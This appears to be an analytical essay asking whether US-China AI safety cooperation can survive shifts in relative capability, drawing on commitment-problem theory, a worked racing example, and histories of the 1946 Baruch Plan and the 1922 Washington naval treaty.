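# AI safety cooperation between rival powers when their relative capability changes

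## The question, and why a power shift can break an agreement

Arms control is any agreed restraint between rivals on weapons or their use. It includes treaties that cap missile numbers or ban a class of weapon, as well as more modest arrangements such as hotlines between capitals and exchanges of military data. States have made such agreements for about three centuries. Since 2023 the United States and China, which build the world's most capable artificial intelligence (AI), have been discussing whether they can reduce some of its risks together, such as criminals or terrorists exploiting the most powerful models.

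The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said in May 2026 that the United States and China could discuss AI because the United States was ahead, and he doubted that the discussions would be the same if China led. He also called keeping the lead "of utmost importance", according to *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models* (Lawder, 2026).

If Bessent is right, the talks depend on a lead that may narrow, widen or pass to the other side. The lead here means the distance between the best American and the best Chinese AI on some stated measure. The question is whether an agreement could survive such a change. Rivals have faced the same problem with battleships and nuclear warheads, and political scientists have a fairly well-developed theory of why a change in relative strength can break an agreement that suited everyone when they made it.

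### Two kinds of agreement and three hypotheses

A limitation agreement caps, cuts or bans a capability, while a risk-reduction agreement lowers the chance of accident or misunderstanding without restricting what either side builds. The direct channel for alerts about serious AI incidents that Washington and Beijing were planning in November 2026 is a risk-reduction agreement. According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), Bessent expected the two countries to keep competing in AI while working together to avoid misunderstandings.

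Thomas Schelling and Morton Halperin, two founders of the modern theory of arms control, had both kinds in mind in 1961. They defined arms control as military cooperation between potential enemies to make war less likely, less destructive and less costly to prepare for. Egel and Vaynman (2021), in *Reconsidering Arms Control Orthodoxy*, complain that analysts quote this definition but fail to apply it, because they think only of large treaties between Washington and Moscow. A power shift (a change in relative capability while an agreement is being negotiated or is in force) can affect the two kinds differently. A cap most restricts the side that could otherwise build the most, so a power shift changes what each party gives up by accepting it, but hardly changes the burden of answering a telephone.

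Relative capability is one side's strength compared with the other's on a stated measure, such as warheads, tonnage, computing power or the performance of AI models. There are three competing hypotheses about which balance of capability makes agreement possible.

The dominance hypothesis holds that rivals agree when one is far ahead. The leader can offer some restraint at little risk, and the weaker side has the most to fear from an unrestrained leader. Bessent's remark is a version of this hypothesis. Egel and Vaynman argue that arms control can preserve an advantage, and that a disadvantaged state may dislike the terms but still prefer them to the alternative. Their examples are the Treaty of Versailles, which disarmed Germany after the First World War, and the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran. Both show that unequal agreements happen, but they are weaker evidence of how long a state will honour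 terms it accepted because it was weak.

Many specialists lean instead towards the parity hypothesis: rivals agree when both regard the balance as roughly equal, even if their forces differ in kind. No rival then has to give up an advantage or accept permanent inferiority, and equal numbers are easy to write into an agreement. Egel and Vaynman want policymakers to drop the assumption that states need rough parity. Their counterexamples refute the strong form of the hypothesis, in which parity is a necessary condition, but not a weaker form in which agreements between equals are easier to reach or last longer.

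The decline hypothesis concerns which side is gaining or losing ground more than the size of the gap between them. A side that is losing ground, and expects to lose more, has a reason to settle while it can still get decent terms. But the same expectation can also lead it to use its strength before it fades. The rising side may prefer to wait, since it will get better terms later. Which pressure is stronger depends on the size and speed of the shift and on how damaging a fight would be.

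### The commitment problem

The standard account comes from research on war. In *Rationalist explanations for war*, Fearon (1995) argued that because fighting is costly, there should always be some settlement beforehand that would leave both sides better off than war. He gave two main reasons why rational governments sometimes fail to reach one. They hide and misrepresent their strength, and they cannot always commit to keeping a bargain.

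Rivals sometimes fail to agree because one side's strength is hidden and they disagree about who is ahead. Before the war of 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain they could beat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff put the chances at fifty-fifty. Japan had no good way to correct the Russian error, because the Russians would have had no reason to believe a bare announcement, and a convincing explanation would have revealed the plan of attack. Better information does not always lead to agreement, though. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, points to Britain in 1939, which moved closer to war as it grew surer of what Hitler wanted.

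The commitment problem can arise even when both sides have complete information. A state that is growing stronger cannot make a binding promise not to demand better terms later. Two rivals could settle today on terms that reflect their current strength, but no court or police force stands above states to hold the rising one to the agreement once it is able to ask for more. The declining state can foresee this. If it expects to lose enough, it is better off fighting now than accepting a bargain that will soon turn against it.

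In Fearon's model the two states divide a prize in every period, without end. Let p₁ be the rising state's chance of winning a war today and p₂ its higher chance from tomorrow onwards. Let c be the cost of war to the declining state, and δ, a number between 0 and 1, the weight that both give to the next period compared with this one. The declining state attacks when

δp₂ − p₁ > c(1 − δ)².

The declining state attacks when the expected fall in its power is too large relative to its losses from fighting. The right-hand side shrinks as δ approaches 1, so states that care more about the future are more exposed to the problem.

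Fearon stresses that a declining state can fear the peace it will have to live with later, even if it does not expect to be attacked. In 1914 German leaders watched Russian military power grow and worried that a stronger Russia could put pressure on Austria-Hungary in the Balkans without going to war. A Russian promise to hold back would have been so plainly unenforceable that it was not worth making. This fear made German leaders much more willing to risk war, but Fearon does not claim that it caused the First World War by itself.

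In the model, a rising state that fears an attack may have reason to avert it by limiting the sources of its new strength or handing some of them over. Fearon sees an example in the old European custom that states which gained territory should let their rivals make compensating gains. An arms limitation agreement could serve the same purpose, provided the declining state can check that the limits are real.

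Powell found a general rule behind Fearon's cases. Bargaining breaks down when the shift in power from one period to the next is larger than the bargaining surplus, which is what is left of the prize after subtracting what each side could secure by force. If fighting destroys a share d of the prize, patient states fight when the declining side's chance of winning is due to drop by more than d/(1 − d). That threshold is about 11 percentage points if fighting would destroy a tenth of the prize, and 50 points if it would destroy a third. Bargains are therefore more likely to hold when fighting would be more destructive. They are also more likely to hold when power shifts slowly, because the rule compares the surplus with the shift in a single period.

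An agreement can also cause the power shift that destroys it. In 1939 Finland refused to give Stalin a few small islands in the Gulf of Finland, largely because the Finns expected any concession to strengthen his position for the next demand. In Powell's analysis, the danger comes from a single concession that transforms the balance of power, such as giving up a mountain pass that would enable its new owner to win. A series of small concessions that each change the balance a little need not lead to war, because the two sides can keep adjusting.

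Powell finds the same structure in coups, long civil wars and even politicians' efforts to stop their successors from changing a policy. A side whose power is fading needs only a wasteful way to lock in a larger share first, which need not involve fighting. A race for a decisive technology can fit this pattern. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, applies Fearon's argument to AI and argues that there is a significant risk of war as one state nears superintelligence.

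### A worked example

In a simple example, two rivals, A and B, divide 100 in each of two periods, so 200 is at stake. A is stronger now but is becoming weaker relative to B. "Racing" means any attempt to take everything that lowers the racer's own payoff. For A, racing lowers it by 10 for each period still to be divided.

If A races now, it has a 70% chance of winning the whole 200. That chance is worth 140, or 120 after subtracting costs of 20. Any deal has to give A at least 120.

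If A waits, B can give it at most the full 100 in the first period. In the second period, A can count only on what racing would bring it then, because B has no reason to give more. Suppose A's chance of winning has fallen to 50%. Racing for the remaining 100 is then worth 50 less 10, or 40. Waiting can therefore bring A up to 140, more than the 120 it could get by racing in the first period, so the deal holds. B could offer as little as 80 in the first period, since that plus the later 40 would match the 120.

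Now suppose A's later chance will be only 20%. Racing in the second period would be worth 20 less 10, or 10, so waiting brings A at most 110. That is less than the 120 A expects from racing now, so the deal fails and A races. Both would do better if B gave up the first 100 and then a little over 20 in the second period. A would have more than 120, and B would keep nearly 80, whereas B's 30% chance in a race is worth only 60, even before costs. B would therefore be willing to promise the extra 10 or so, but A has no reason to believe the promise, because when the second period comes B can offer 10 and A will have to take it. With these numbers, the deal breaks whenever A's later chance is below 30%.

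Now suppose that any race also causes accidents that reduce each side's payoff by 30. Racing now is worth 90 to A instead of 120. Racing later, with a 20% chance of winning, would leave A worse off than doing nothing, so B doesn't need to offer A anything in the second period. But A can still get the full 100 from the first period by waiting, which is more than 90, so the deal survives the same shift that broke it before.

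| A's later chance of winning | Accident cost to each side | Value to A of racing now | Value to A of waiting, if B gives up the first 100 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 120 | 140 | Deal holds |
| 20% | 0 | 120 | 110 | Deal fails |
| 20% | 30 | 90 | 100 | Deal holds |

The deal in the last row is not generous to A. Accidents have made A's threat to race less believable, so B can get an agreement by offering less. The deal lasts because breaking it has become unattractive.

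These results assume that A cares about the second period as much as the first. If A discounted the second period, including its costs, by more than a fifth, the deal would hold at a 20% chance even without accidents, which matches Fearon's finding about patience. The results also assume that B takes all of the later surplus, meaning everything the two save by not racing in the second period. Suppose A took it instead, and racing cost B 10 as well. B could then insist only on the 70 that a race would bring it, A would get 30, and waiting would be worth 130. The deal would hold until A's later chance fell below 10%. So a declining state that can expect to bargain well later has less reason to break the deal now.

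The accident result is more fragile than it looks in the table, because it depends on the loss A expects. If A thinks there is a one-in-three chance of losing 30, the expected loss is 10. Racing now is then worth 110, waiting is worth 100, and the deal fails. The deal holds only if A expects a loss of at least 20, which requires at least a two-in-three chance of the accident. Smaller expected losses do not help at all, because they reduce the value of racing later, which is A's only leverage in the second period, by as much as they reduce the value of racing now.

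A's choice also depends on who would suffer from an accident. A still races if accidents would harm only B, because the risk doesn't change A's calculation, but it holds back if they would harm only A. Fear of accidents therefore preserves an agreement only if the side losing ground feels it, and that side is the leader when it expects its rival to catch up. Formal models of AI races also let the danger grow as the racers cut corners on safety. This example keeps the danger fixed and assumes that both sides agree about its size, though real governments may well disagree.

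### Relative gains

An older and more basic objection is that a state may refuse a bargain that makes both sides better off because its rival would gain more. Grieco (1988) made this argument in *Anarchy and the limits of cooperation* against the liberal institutionalists, who held that international institutions could help states cooperate even without a government above them. He argued that they had misread the realists, who see states as fearing for their survival and therefore comparing their own gains with their partner's.

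Grieco put this in a formula. If a state gains V from a deal and its partner gains W, the deal is worth V − k(W − V) to the state, where k measures how much the state minds the gap. When one side gains 10 and the other 20, a k of 0.5 makes the deal worth 5 to the side that gains less, and that side will accept. With k above 1, the deal's value to that side is negative, and that side will refuse a gain of 10 to deny its rival 20. Grieco expected k to be larger between adversaries than between allies.

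Duncan Snidal replied with models in which concern for relative gains has a real but narrow effect. It impedes cooperation between two states and can turn a mild conflict of interest into a prisoner's dilemma, the game in which each player does better by cheating whatever the other does. The concern matters much less if the situation was not a prisoner's dilemma to begin with, and less still when there are more than two competitors.

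Competition at the AI frontier is close to the two-player case in which Snidal agreed with Grieco. But a channel for warning each other about accidents doesn't look much like a prisoner's dilemma, because neither side gains much by ignoring a warning. The objection is therefore stronger against limitation agreements than against risk-reduction agreements.

In Powell's account, states need not care about the gap for its own sake. A government that cares only about its own welfare will still worry about a rival's gains if the rival can later use them to fight it. If using force would do the rival more harm than good, the worry fades and cooperation becomes possible. The best connection I find between the two literatures is that, for Powell, a relative gain is dangerous for the same reason a power shift is, because the winner cannot credibly promise not to use it.

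### Why arms control is rare

Power shifts cannot fully explain why agreements fail, because rivals whose relative strength is steady also fail to agree. World military spending came to about $2.7 trillion in 2016, and almost none of it was limited by any agreement. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman 2019) argues that fear of secret cheating is an incomplete explanation. A state that wants to prove its good faith can open its bases and factories to inspectors. With enough access, the other side would catch any violation at once and would not need to rely on trust.

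The obstacle Coe and Vaynman identify is the transparency-security trade-off. Monitoring must reveal enough to prove compliance, but not so much that it threatens the security of the inspected state. For example, an inspector who confirms that a base holds no banned missiles also learns how to attack it.

Their model has one state that might arm and another that watches it. If the watcher's own spies and satellites would catch cheating often enough to deter it, the two can make a deal without inspections. Otherwise, the state that might arm has to open up enough that cheating isn't worth the risk, but not so much that the watcher, given what it learns, would do better to attack or build up its own forces than to keep the deal. An agreement is then possible only if some level of openness meets both conditions. If openness revealed nothing of military use, a deal would always be available,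 however strong the temptation to cheat. The trade-off is thus a commitment problem of its own, since the watcher cannot bind itself to ignore what it learns.

An agreement needs more monitoring when cheating would be quick, decisive or hard to tell from civilian work. Coe and Vaynman expect warships, which are large and slow to build, to be easier to limit than cyber weapons of similar effect. AI models look more like cyber weapons because they are software with many civilian uses. States can accept less monitoring when it could also expose other secrets kept near whatever is being limited.

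The evidence comes from three settings. The clearest is Iraq between the Gulf War of 1991 and the American invasion of 2003. Iraq had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996 but went on obstructing inspectors, mostly at Saddam Hussein's palaces and the offices of the Special Security Office, which was responsible for both hiding the weapons programmes and protecting Saddam. The United States was trying to overthrow him, and the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams. On captured tapes, Saddam and senior officials discuss whether the latest demands would endanger the regime. American leaders mostly took the obstruction as proof of hidden weapons.

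Between the world wars, the great powers limited large warships, which spies could count, but failed to limit armies and air forces, which would have needed inspections. British ministers opposed inspections because inspectors would see how little Britain had in store, which the First Lord of the Admiralty called the "bareness of the cupboard". In 1951, a CIA report warned that thorough inspection would make Soviet concealment harder but American disclosures more likely. Satellites later made some Cold War limits possible without inspectors.

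The documents are good evidence that governments worried about the trade-off. Coe and Vaynman also calculate that the arms races in their three settings account for almost 40% of all military spending in the past two centuries. That figure measures how large the races were, but nobody knows how much of the money a safer form of inspection would have saved.

The cases differ on whether an imbalance of power makes inspection easier or harder. A dominant side can sometimes impose openness that an equal would refuse. Allied inspectors in Germany after 1919 had intrusive access, and British and French officials believed that the system worked. Iraq also faced a dominant side, but American strength was what made inspection so dangerous to Saddam. Britain's hidden weakness suggests a further difficulty, since declining powers may have more weakness to hide just when their rivals want a closer look.

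Coe and Vaynman name three things that could ease the trade-off: a third party that both sides trust to report only violations, better sensors for watching from a distance, and more open societies.

### Domestic change as a rival explanation

Domestic politics may also explain when rivals reach arms control agreements better than the balance of power does. Vaynman's *Enemies in Agreement* (February 2026) attributes the agreements to political upheaval inside one of the rivals, such as a new leader, a reshuffled cabinet or unrest in the streets. The book's dataset contains about 225 agreements since 1713, which makes them only somewhat more common than wars between states. The parties include evenly matched rivals as well as victors and the enemies they defeated.

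Upheaval matters because it makes foreign governments less sure of their earlier judgments. Suppose a state is 90% certain that its adversary would cheat, so it does not bother to negotiate. A change of leadership may lower that figure towards 50%, even without a clear sign that the new leader is friendlier. Cooperation is then worth a gamble, provided that intensive monitoring guards against cheating. Vaynman calls this path "risking". In "hedging", states start out confident enough in each other to rely on an informal understanding. When they become less sure, they put it in writing and add some light monitoring, such as an exchange of reports.

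Vaynman supports the argument with statistical analysis and case studies, including Cold War treaties. The argument competes directly with the three hypotheses, since a leader can lose office suddenly without any change in the balance of power. When the Soviet Union signed its most far-reaching treaties with the United States in the late 1980s, it was in decline and also had a new leader, Mikhail Gorbachev. Both decline and domestic change would lead us to expect agreement, so we can't use these treaties alone to choose between the two explanations. The reasons participants gave at the time help somewhat, as do cases in which only the balance of power or only domestic politics changed.

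Warm relations are a less convincing explanation for why rivals reach agreements. Egel and Vaynman note that Washington and Moscow signed one major arms treaty in 1972, during a thaw, but another in 1987, after negotiating through a tense period.

### What a few well-known cases can show

The cases that bear most directly on the three hypotheses are well known. They include the American plan of 1946 for international control of atomic energy, the naval treaties between the world wars, the Soviet-American nuclear treaties, hotlines, rules for incidents at sea, aid for nuclear safety, and China's dealings with nuclear agreements since 1963. These cases are useful because relative capability changed during the negotiation or the agreement, and the governments left a record of their reasons. Together they cover dominance, parity and decline. Four facts matter in each case: the balance of capability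 when one side offered or signed the deal, how each side expected the balance to change, what happened to the deal when the balance changed, and the reasons the parties gave.

A list chosen in this way cannot yield a success rate. It includes only a small part of Vaynman's 225 agreements and favors famous ones, and people remember triumphs and collapses better than agreements that quietly worked or lapsed. Most of the failures are missing. If rivals never open talks because one of them expects to be stronger in five years, there is no treaty to study, though this is the outcome we would expect from the commitment problem. The cases are also not independent. Several involve the same two governments, sometimes the same negotiators, and later treaties often copied earlier ones, so counting them as separate trials would make the evidence look stronger than it is.

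The cases are better suited to testing claims about what must or cannot happen. One durable arms control agreement between clearly unequal powers would refute the view that lasting arms control requires parity. The cases can also show whether governments, as Fearon and Powell suppose, considered where the balance of power was heading and what the other side would demand once it had shifted.

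## The Baruch Plan of 1946, offered under a nuclear monopoly

In June 1946 the United States was the only country with atomic bombs, and it offered to give them up. Under its proposal, known as the Baruch Plan, an international authority would have taken over all dangerous nuclear work worldwide. The Soviet Union refused, and it tested its own bomb on 29 August 1949.

The United States had a nuclear monopoly in 1946 but few bombs. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) puts the American stockpile at fewer than 20 bombs in 1947, and it was probably no larger at the time of the offer. The American army had also discharged nearly 7 million soldiers by April 1946, according to *The Baruch Plan* (Wu, 1972), a study for Congress, while the Soviet Union kept its large armies. American dominance was therefore limited to one weapon, which the United States needed to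 offset Soviet strength on the ground.

### From the Acheson-Lilienthal report to Baruch

In January 1946 the secretary of state, James Byrnes, asked a committee under his deputy, Dean Acheson, to work out a policy on international control. The committee turned to a board of consultants led by David Lilienthal, who ran a large public power agency. The board included J. Robert Oppenheimer, the physicist who had directed the Los Alamos weapons laboratory. Their *Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (1946) is better known as the Acheson-Lilienthal report.

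The consultants proposed international ownership because they did not believe that inspectors alone could stop a country from building bombs. Most of the steps in producing nuclear fuel are the same for peaceful and military purposes. An Atomic Development Authority would control the world's uranium and thorium and run every dangerous plant, while nations could do safer work under licence. This would make inspection easier, because any dangerous plant not run by the Authority would be illegal whatever its stated purpose.

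The Authority would also spread its plants among several countries, so that no single country would be left with all of them if the system collapsed. The consultants estimated that a government that seized a plant would need about a year to make enough bombs to pose a serious threat. Other governments could use that year to respond, if necessary by going to war.

At first the consultants said almost nothing about the order in which this would happen. Acheson's committee made them add a section on stages. One member, the science administrator Vannevar Bush, argued that giving up the monopoly in a single step would leave the Soviet Union militarily superior. Acheson wanted the early stages to show whether other countries were acting in good faith. The consultants disliked writing distrust into the plan but agreed to discuss stages in general terms. They left open when the United States would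 stop making bombs, and Acheson made clear in his covering letter that even the founding of the Authority would not oblige the country to stop.

President Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a 75-year-old financier whom Congress trusted, to present the American position to the new United Nations Atomic Energy Commission. Baruch refused to be a "messenger boy" for somebody else's report. According to OSTI's *international control*, a history from the US Department of Energy, he accepted most of the report but made one major change, on enforcement. Zaidi and Dafoe think he changed more than that, weakening the Authority and leaving more of the mining and refining to private companies.

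Baruch thought the consultants' plan would do little more than warn of violations. He wanted punishment for violators to be guaranteed, which meant that no permanent member of the Security Council could be allowed to veto it. Acheson's and Lilienthal's groups unanimously opposed the idea of sanctions as unworkable, but Truman approved it.

### The two proposals

Baruch presented the plan on 14 June 1946, in a speech reproduced in Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946). A treaty would set up the Authority and fix the stages by which it took control. One of its earliest tasks would be to survey the world's uranium and thorium and bring them under its control. It would manage all dangerous plants, have the sole right to study atomic explosives, and send its staff freely in and out of every country. The United States would wait until an adequate system of control was working, with punishments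 in place, though Baruch did not define "adequate". It would then stop making bombs, dispose of those it had and hand over everything it knew.

Five days later Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet representative, proposed the opposite order. States would first sign a convention banning atomic weapons and destroy existing ones within three months. Two committees would meanwhile work on exchanging scientific information and on ways to ensure compliance. *Atomic Energy Control* (N.Z. Press Association) reported that in late July Gromyko told a private meeting that the Americans greatly exaggerated the importance of inspection, and that only cooperation among nations could guarantee control.

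| | Baruch Plan | Gromyko proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Comes first | Treaty, Authority and survey of raw materials | Ban on making and using atomic weapons |
| American bombs | Disposed of once control works, no date given | Destroyed within three months |
| Verification | International ownership of dangerous plants, plus inspection | For a committee to work out |
| Punishment | Security Council, without a veto | National laws and the Security Council, with the veto |

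### Why the order mattered

Both governments claimed to want a world without national atomic arsenals. They disagreed about who would be exposed on the way there.

If the process had stopped halfway through Baruch's sequence, the Soviet Union would already have disclosed its uranium deposits, admitted foreign inspectors and given up its bomb project. The United States would still have had its bombs, and at least in the early stages every working plant would have been on American soil. The consultants had mentioned this advantage to reassure Americans. Zaidi and Dafoe call it a "hidden U.S. veto", because Washington could have learned a good deal in the early stages and then walked away. Henry Wallace, the secretary of commerce, made the same objection at the time. He argued that the Soviet Union had only two cards, American ignorance of its scientific progress and of its uranium, and that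 Washington wanted to see both before deciding whether to continue the game. Truman later removed Wallace from the cabinet over his public criticism of American policy.

Gromyko's proposed sequence would have exposed the United States instead. After three months it would have had no bombs, no inspectors in the Soviet Union and no assurance that a second agreement, on control, would follow. Wu notes that even the Soviet side accepted that nobody could guarantee the second agreement. American engineers could have rebuilt the stockpile, but in the meantime the United States would have had little to counter the Soviet army.

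The two concessions also differed in how easily they could be reversed. The United States could have built more bombs, but the Soviet Union could not have made the locations of its mines and laboratories secret again once foreigners had seen them.

The commitment problem therefore affected both sides. The Soviet Union, as the rising power, could not credibly promise to stay without a bomb after the Americans had destroyed theirs. Baruch proposed stopping the Soviet project first, under international control, but that would have left the Soviet Union weaker than if it had continued, and the United States could not bind itself to disarm at the last stage instead of demanding more.

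There was no court above states to enforce an agreement, so Baruch proposed that violators be punished without any country having a veto. On paper, this applied equally to the United States, which would have lost its veto over atomic matters. But no other country had atomic bombs, so it is hard to see who could have forced the Americans to give theirs up. Dmitri Skobeltsyn, a physicist who advised the Soviet delegation, expected any international authority to be American in practice.

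Smaller steps of the kind Powell describes might have helped. The two sides could in principle have traded a few bombs for access to each group of mines. An American draft of December 1945 would have let one stage begin before the previous one was complete, but Baruch's delegation never specified at which stage the United States would give up its bombs. In July 1946 Truman wrote to Baruch that "we should not under any circumstances throw away our gun" until the rest of the world could not arm. When the Commission debated the point in 1947, the delegates could not agree on what "destruction" of a bomb meant, since the nuclear fuel inside it would still exist.

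### A lead that both sides expected to end

Truman's government accepted from the start that the monopoly was temporary, but there was disagreement over how long it would last. In 1944 Bush and James Conant, another senior science adviser, had estimated that the American and British lead would last three or four years at most, according to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*. Later American estimates of how long the Soviet Union would need to build a bomb ranged from 5 to 25 years. In 1948 General Leslie Groves, who had run the wartime bomb project, was still comparing Soviet industry to an oxcart and American industry to an automobile. The first Soviet test came four years after the first American one. Wu argues that the long estimates encouraged Washington to think it could get international control on its own terms.

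Soviet leaders also expected the gap to close. Foreign minister Vyacheslav Molotov warned publicly in October 1946 that the side without atomic bombs might acquire them, "and perhaps something else". In February 1947, as recorded in the UN Security Council's *106th meeting* (1947), Gromyko accused the United States of trying to secure a monopoly, but called that aim an illusion because no country could keep one indefinitely. His other main complaint was that the American proposals postponed a ban on atomic weapons until a broad control system was in place, which could take any length of time.

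The talks deadlocked before the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb, so the test cannot have been the cause, although the expectation of it probably contributed. At the end of December 1946 the Commission voted ten to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, to approve a report based largely on the American proposals, but the Soviet Union could veto the plan in the Security Council. The Commission declared an impasse in May 1948, more than a year before the Soviet test, and the General Assembly suspended the talks in November 1949.

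### Stalin, the veto and American motives

Historians have blamed the failure on Stalin, on Baruch's veto clause and on Washington's insincerity. The best evidence on Stalin comes from cables in his personal files, which the historian David Holloway discusses in the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*. In August 1945, ten months before Baruch presented his plan, Stalin had ordered a crash programme to build the bomb. In October 1946 Skobeltsyn complained to his superiors that the Soviet position looked weak because the Soviet Union seemed to oppose verification altogether. A few weeks later Molotov suggested adding a call for permanent international control and special inspection bodies within the Security Council system, and Stalin agreed.

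Molotov's stated reason for this was that the Americans were attacking the Soviet proposals because they left out control, so it may not have been a move towards a deal. Holloway concludes that the two men paid close attention to their position at the United Nations, but that this does not mean they thought an agreement was possible or even desirable. A credible counter-proposal also helped deny the United States any political benefit from its monopoly.

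About forty years later, Gromyko said that Stalin "would not have given up the creation of his own atomic bomb", and that Stalin well understood that Truman would not give up atomic weapons either. If that was Stalin's reasoning, he may have refused partly because he did not believe the American promise. We cannot tell from the remark what he would have done if he had believed it. It is also a late recollection by a man who had argued the Soviet case.

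The veto clause gave Moscow an easy target. Gromyko attacked it in his first response and again in July 1946, as a threat to great-power unanimity. In 1947 the Soviet Union proposed letting the control body take some decisions by majority vote. Wu thinks the Americans should have explored this opening and blames Baruch's stubbornness, but he had resigned by then.

Even so, the clause is the least convincing explanation. Acheson, Wallace and the columnist Walter Lippmann all pointed out that a veto would hardly matter after a serious violation, because the other countries could still go to war. In its first detailed attack on the plan, the Soviet press concentrated on the stages and asked why the United States should be free to keep making bombs through most of the process. Dropping the clause would not have answered that objection or ended Soviet opposition to permanent foreign inspectors.

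The case against Washington is stronger, although it depends on whose intentions we mean. Zaidi and Dafoe find every indication that the consultants believed in their plan. They also judge that by mid-1946 the administration had given up hope of international control and was negotiating for propaganda. The United States tested atomic bombs at Bikini in July, less than a month after Baruch's speech. As American troops went home, giving up the bomb became harder still. Bernhard Bechhoefer, a former State Department official, wrote that by January 1947 Soviet acceptance would have left the United States "naked".

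None of this proves that Baruch designed the plan to fail, though some historians suspect it. Truman's remark about the gun shows that he was unwilling to disarm first, but it doesn't show that he hoped the Soviets would refuse.

On balance, the archival evidence suggests that Stalin would not have stopped his bomb project on any terms Washington was likely to offer. It does not show that he would have refused every deal, since nobody offered him one in which the Americans disarmed early and verifiably. Zaidi and Dafoe think the plan failed for several reasons, each sufficient on its own, and they caution that historians have written much less about the Soviet side than the American one.

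### What dominance could obtain

The monopoly let the United States write the proposal under discussion, and it may have helped to win the ten votes. It did not win Soviet consent, which counts against the dominance hypothesis. Stalin feared the leading power but did not have to settle with it, because he could build a bomb within a few years. Wu sees a lasting Soviet reluctance to negotiate from an inferior military position, which fits the parity hypothesis better.

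Germany accepted unequal terms at Versailles after losing a war, whereas the Soviet Union had just won one and had a large army, so it was in a position to refuse. The 1946 offer suggests a narrower rule, that a leading power will struggle to get agreement when its rival can refuse, expects to catch up soon, and would have to stop catching up before the leader gave up anything important. Proposals for China to accept terms on AI while it is behind could meet the same objection.

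Nobody signed the Baruch Plan, so it cannot show how long an agreement made while one side is dominant would last. It was also unusually demanding, requiring international ownership of the nuclear industry and foreign inspectors throughout a closed country. Stalin's refusal of those terms is weak evidence that he would have refused a more modest request, such as an exchange of information about accidents.

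## Naval limits from 1922 to 1939 and the rise of Japan

Twenty-five years before the Baruch Plan, the United States had also made its rivals an offer from a position of strength, and they accepted it. In November 1921 the secretary of state, Charles Evans Hughes, opened a conference in Washington by proposing that the main naval powers stop building battleships and scrap some of those they had. The resulting treaty limited Japan to three-fifths of American or British battleship strength. Japan tolerated this limit for almost thirteen years, then gave notice that it would leave on the first date the treaty allowed.

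### Why three navies wanted a deal

Britain still had the world's most powerful navy in 1921, but the United States was building seven battleships and six battle cruisers, and Japan had just launched the Mutsu, the largest battleship afloat. *The Washington Conference, 1921-22* (Goldstein and Maurer, 1994) describes a British Empire at its greatest extent but short of the means to defend it. Four years of war had weakened the economy, while revolts in Ireland and India and fighting in Egypt and Afghanistan stretched the army. The foreign secretary, Lord Curzon, said the aim was now "to keep what we have obtained". Accepting equality with the United States meant giving up naval supremacy, but Britain was likely to lose that anyway, and equality was better than second place after a ruinous arms race.

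According to Fanning's *Peace and Disarmament* (1994), only the United States, of the three, could afford such a race. Its advantage lay more in the ships it could build than in the ships it had, so that advantage depended on Congress. The navy was already the largest item in the federal budget, and the new Republican administration wanted to save money. Hughes was therefore offering to give up ships that Congress might never have paid for, though London and Tokyo could not count on that. The American naval experts would have preferred to finish the building programme first, and they wanted any agreement to expire in 1928, though they privately thought another six years would do no harm.

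Japan had the most to fear from a naval race. Count Hayashi, its new ambassador in London, said in a December 1920 newspaper interview (held in New Zealand's Papers Past archive) that Japan could not afford one. He wanted eight battleships and eight battle cruisers, but expected that even with these the navy would be less than half as strong as the American one. A treaty that gave Japan 60% of American strength was better than what he expected from building. Kato Tomosaburo, the navy minister and head of the Japanese delegation, recognised that limits would also shrink the American fleet and make it less of a threat in the Pacific, according to the National WWII Museum's *The Washington Naval Conference of 1921-22*.

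All three governments therefore had reason to expect the United States to pull ahead without a deal. Britain and Japan settled before that happened, as the decline hypothesis predicts. The United States had a real prospect of dominance but had not yet achieved it, and Hughes could trade that prospect away without giving up much.

### The Washington terms

The five-power treaty of 6 February 1922, printed in Foreign Relations of the United States' *Conference on the Limitation of Armament* (1922), limited capital ships (battleships and battle cruisers) to 525,000 tons each for the United States and the British Empire, 315,000 for Japan, and 175,000 each for France and Italy. The ratio for the three largest navies was thus 5:5:3. These totals applied to replacements. In the meantime, those three navies kept the ships named in the treaty (eighteen American, twenty-two British and ten Japanese)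 and disposed of all their other capital ships, finished or unfinished. They had six months to make these unfit for combat and eighteen months to sink, scrap or convert them.

Apart from a few listed exceptions, no signatory could start a new capital ship for ten years from November 1921. No new ship could exceed 35,000 tons or carry guns larger than 16 inches. Hughes had wanted Japan to scrap the Mutsu. When Japan refused, the United States completed two more modern battleships and Britain built two new ones as compensation. Fearon describes an old European custom of compensating gains, and it worked here on a small scale.

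The treaty also froze fortifications and naval bases on many Pacific islands. The United States could not strengthen the Philippines or Guam, but it could fortify Hawaii. Britain accepted the same freeze at Hong Kong, and Japan accepted it in Formosa and several island chains. The freeze mattered as much as the ratio, because a fleet fighting far from a protected base loses much of its strength. With 60% of the American or British tonnage in capital ships, Japan came close to superiority in its own waters.

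There were no inspectors. Governments simply told each other the names, dimensions and building dates of replacement ships.

The United States had an unusual advantage in the negotiations because a secret code-breaking office under Herbert Yardley was reading Japan's diplomatic telegrams. The Japanese delegates were asking for 70% of American strength, but an instruction of 28 November 1921, which the office decrypted, allowed them to fall back to 60% if the Pacific fortifications stayed as they were. *The Impact of Herbert O. Yardley* (Nedved, 2023) describes this as the office's most celebrated achievement. The American limit was 525,000 tons, so the difference between 70% and 60% was 52,500 tons, or one and a half of the largest battleships the treaty allowed.

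NSA's *The Black Chamber* (2021) judges the decrypts to have been of mixed importance, since some arrived late and repeated what newspapers had already printed. They still helped Hughes hold out for the minimum Japan would accept. In Fearon's terms, the decrypts solved the problem of hidden information for the United States, but they could not make Japan content with the result.

### Cruisers, Geneva and London

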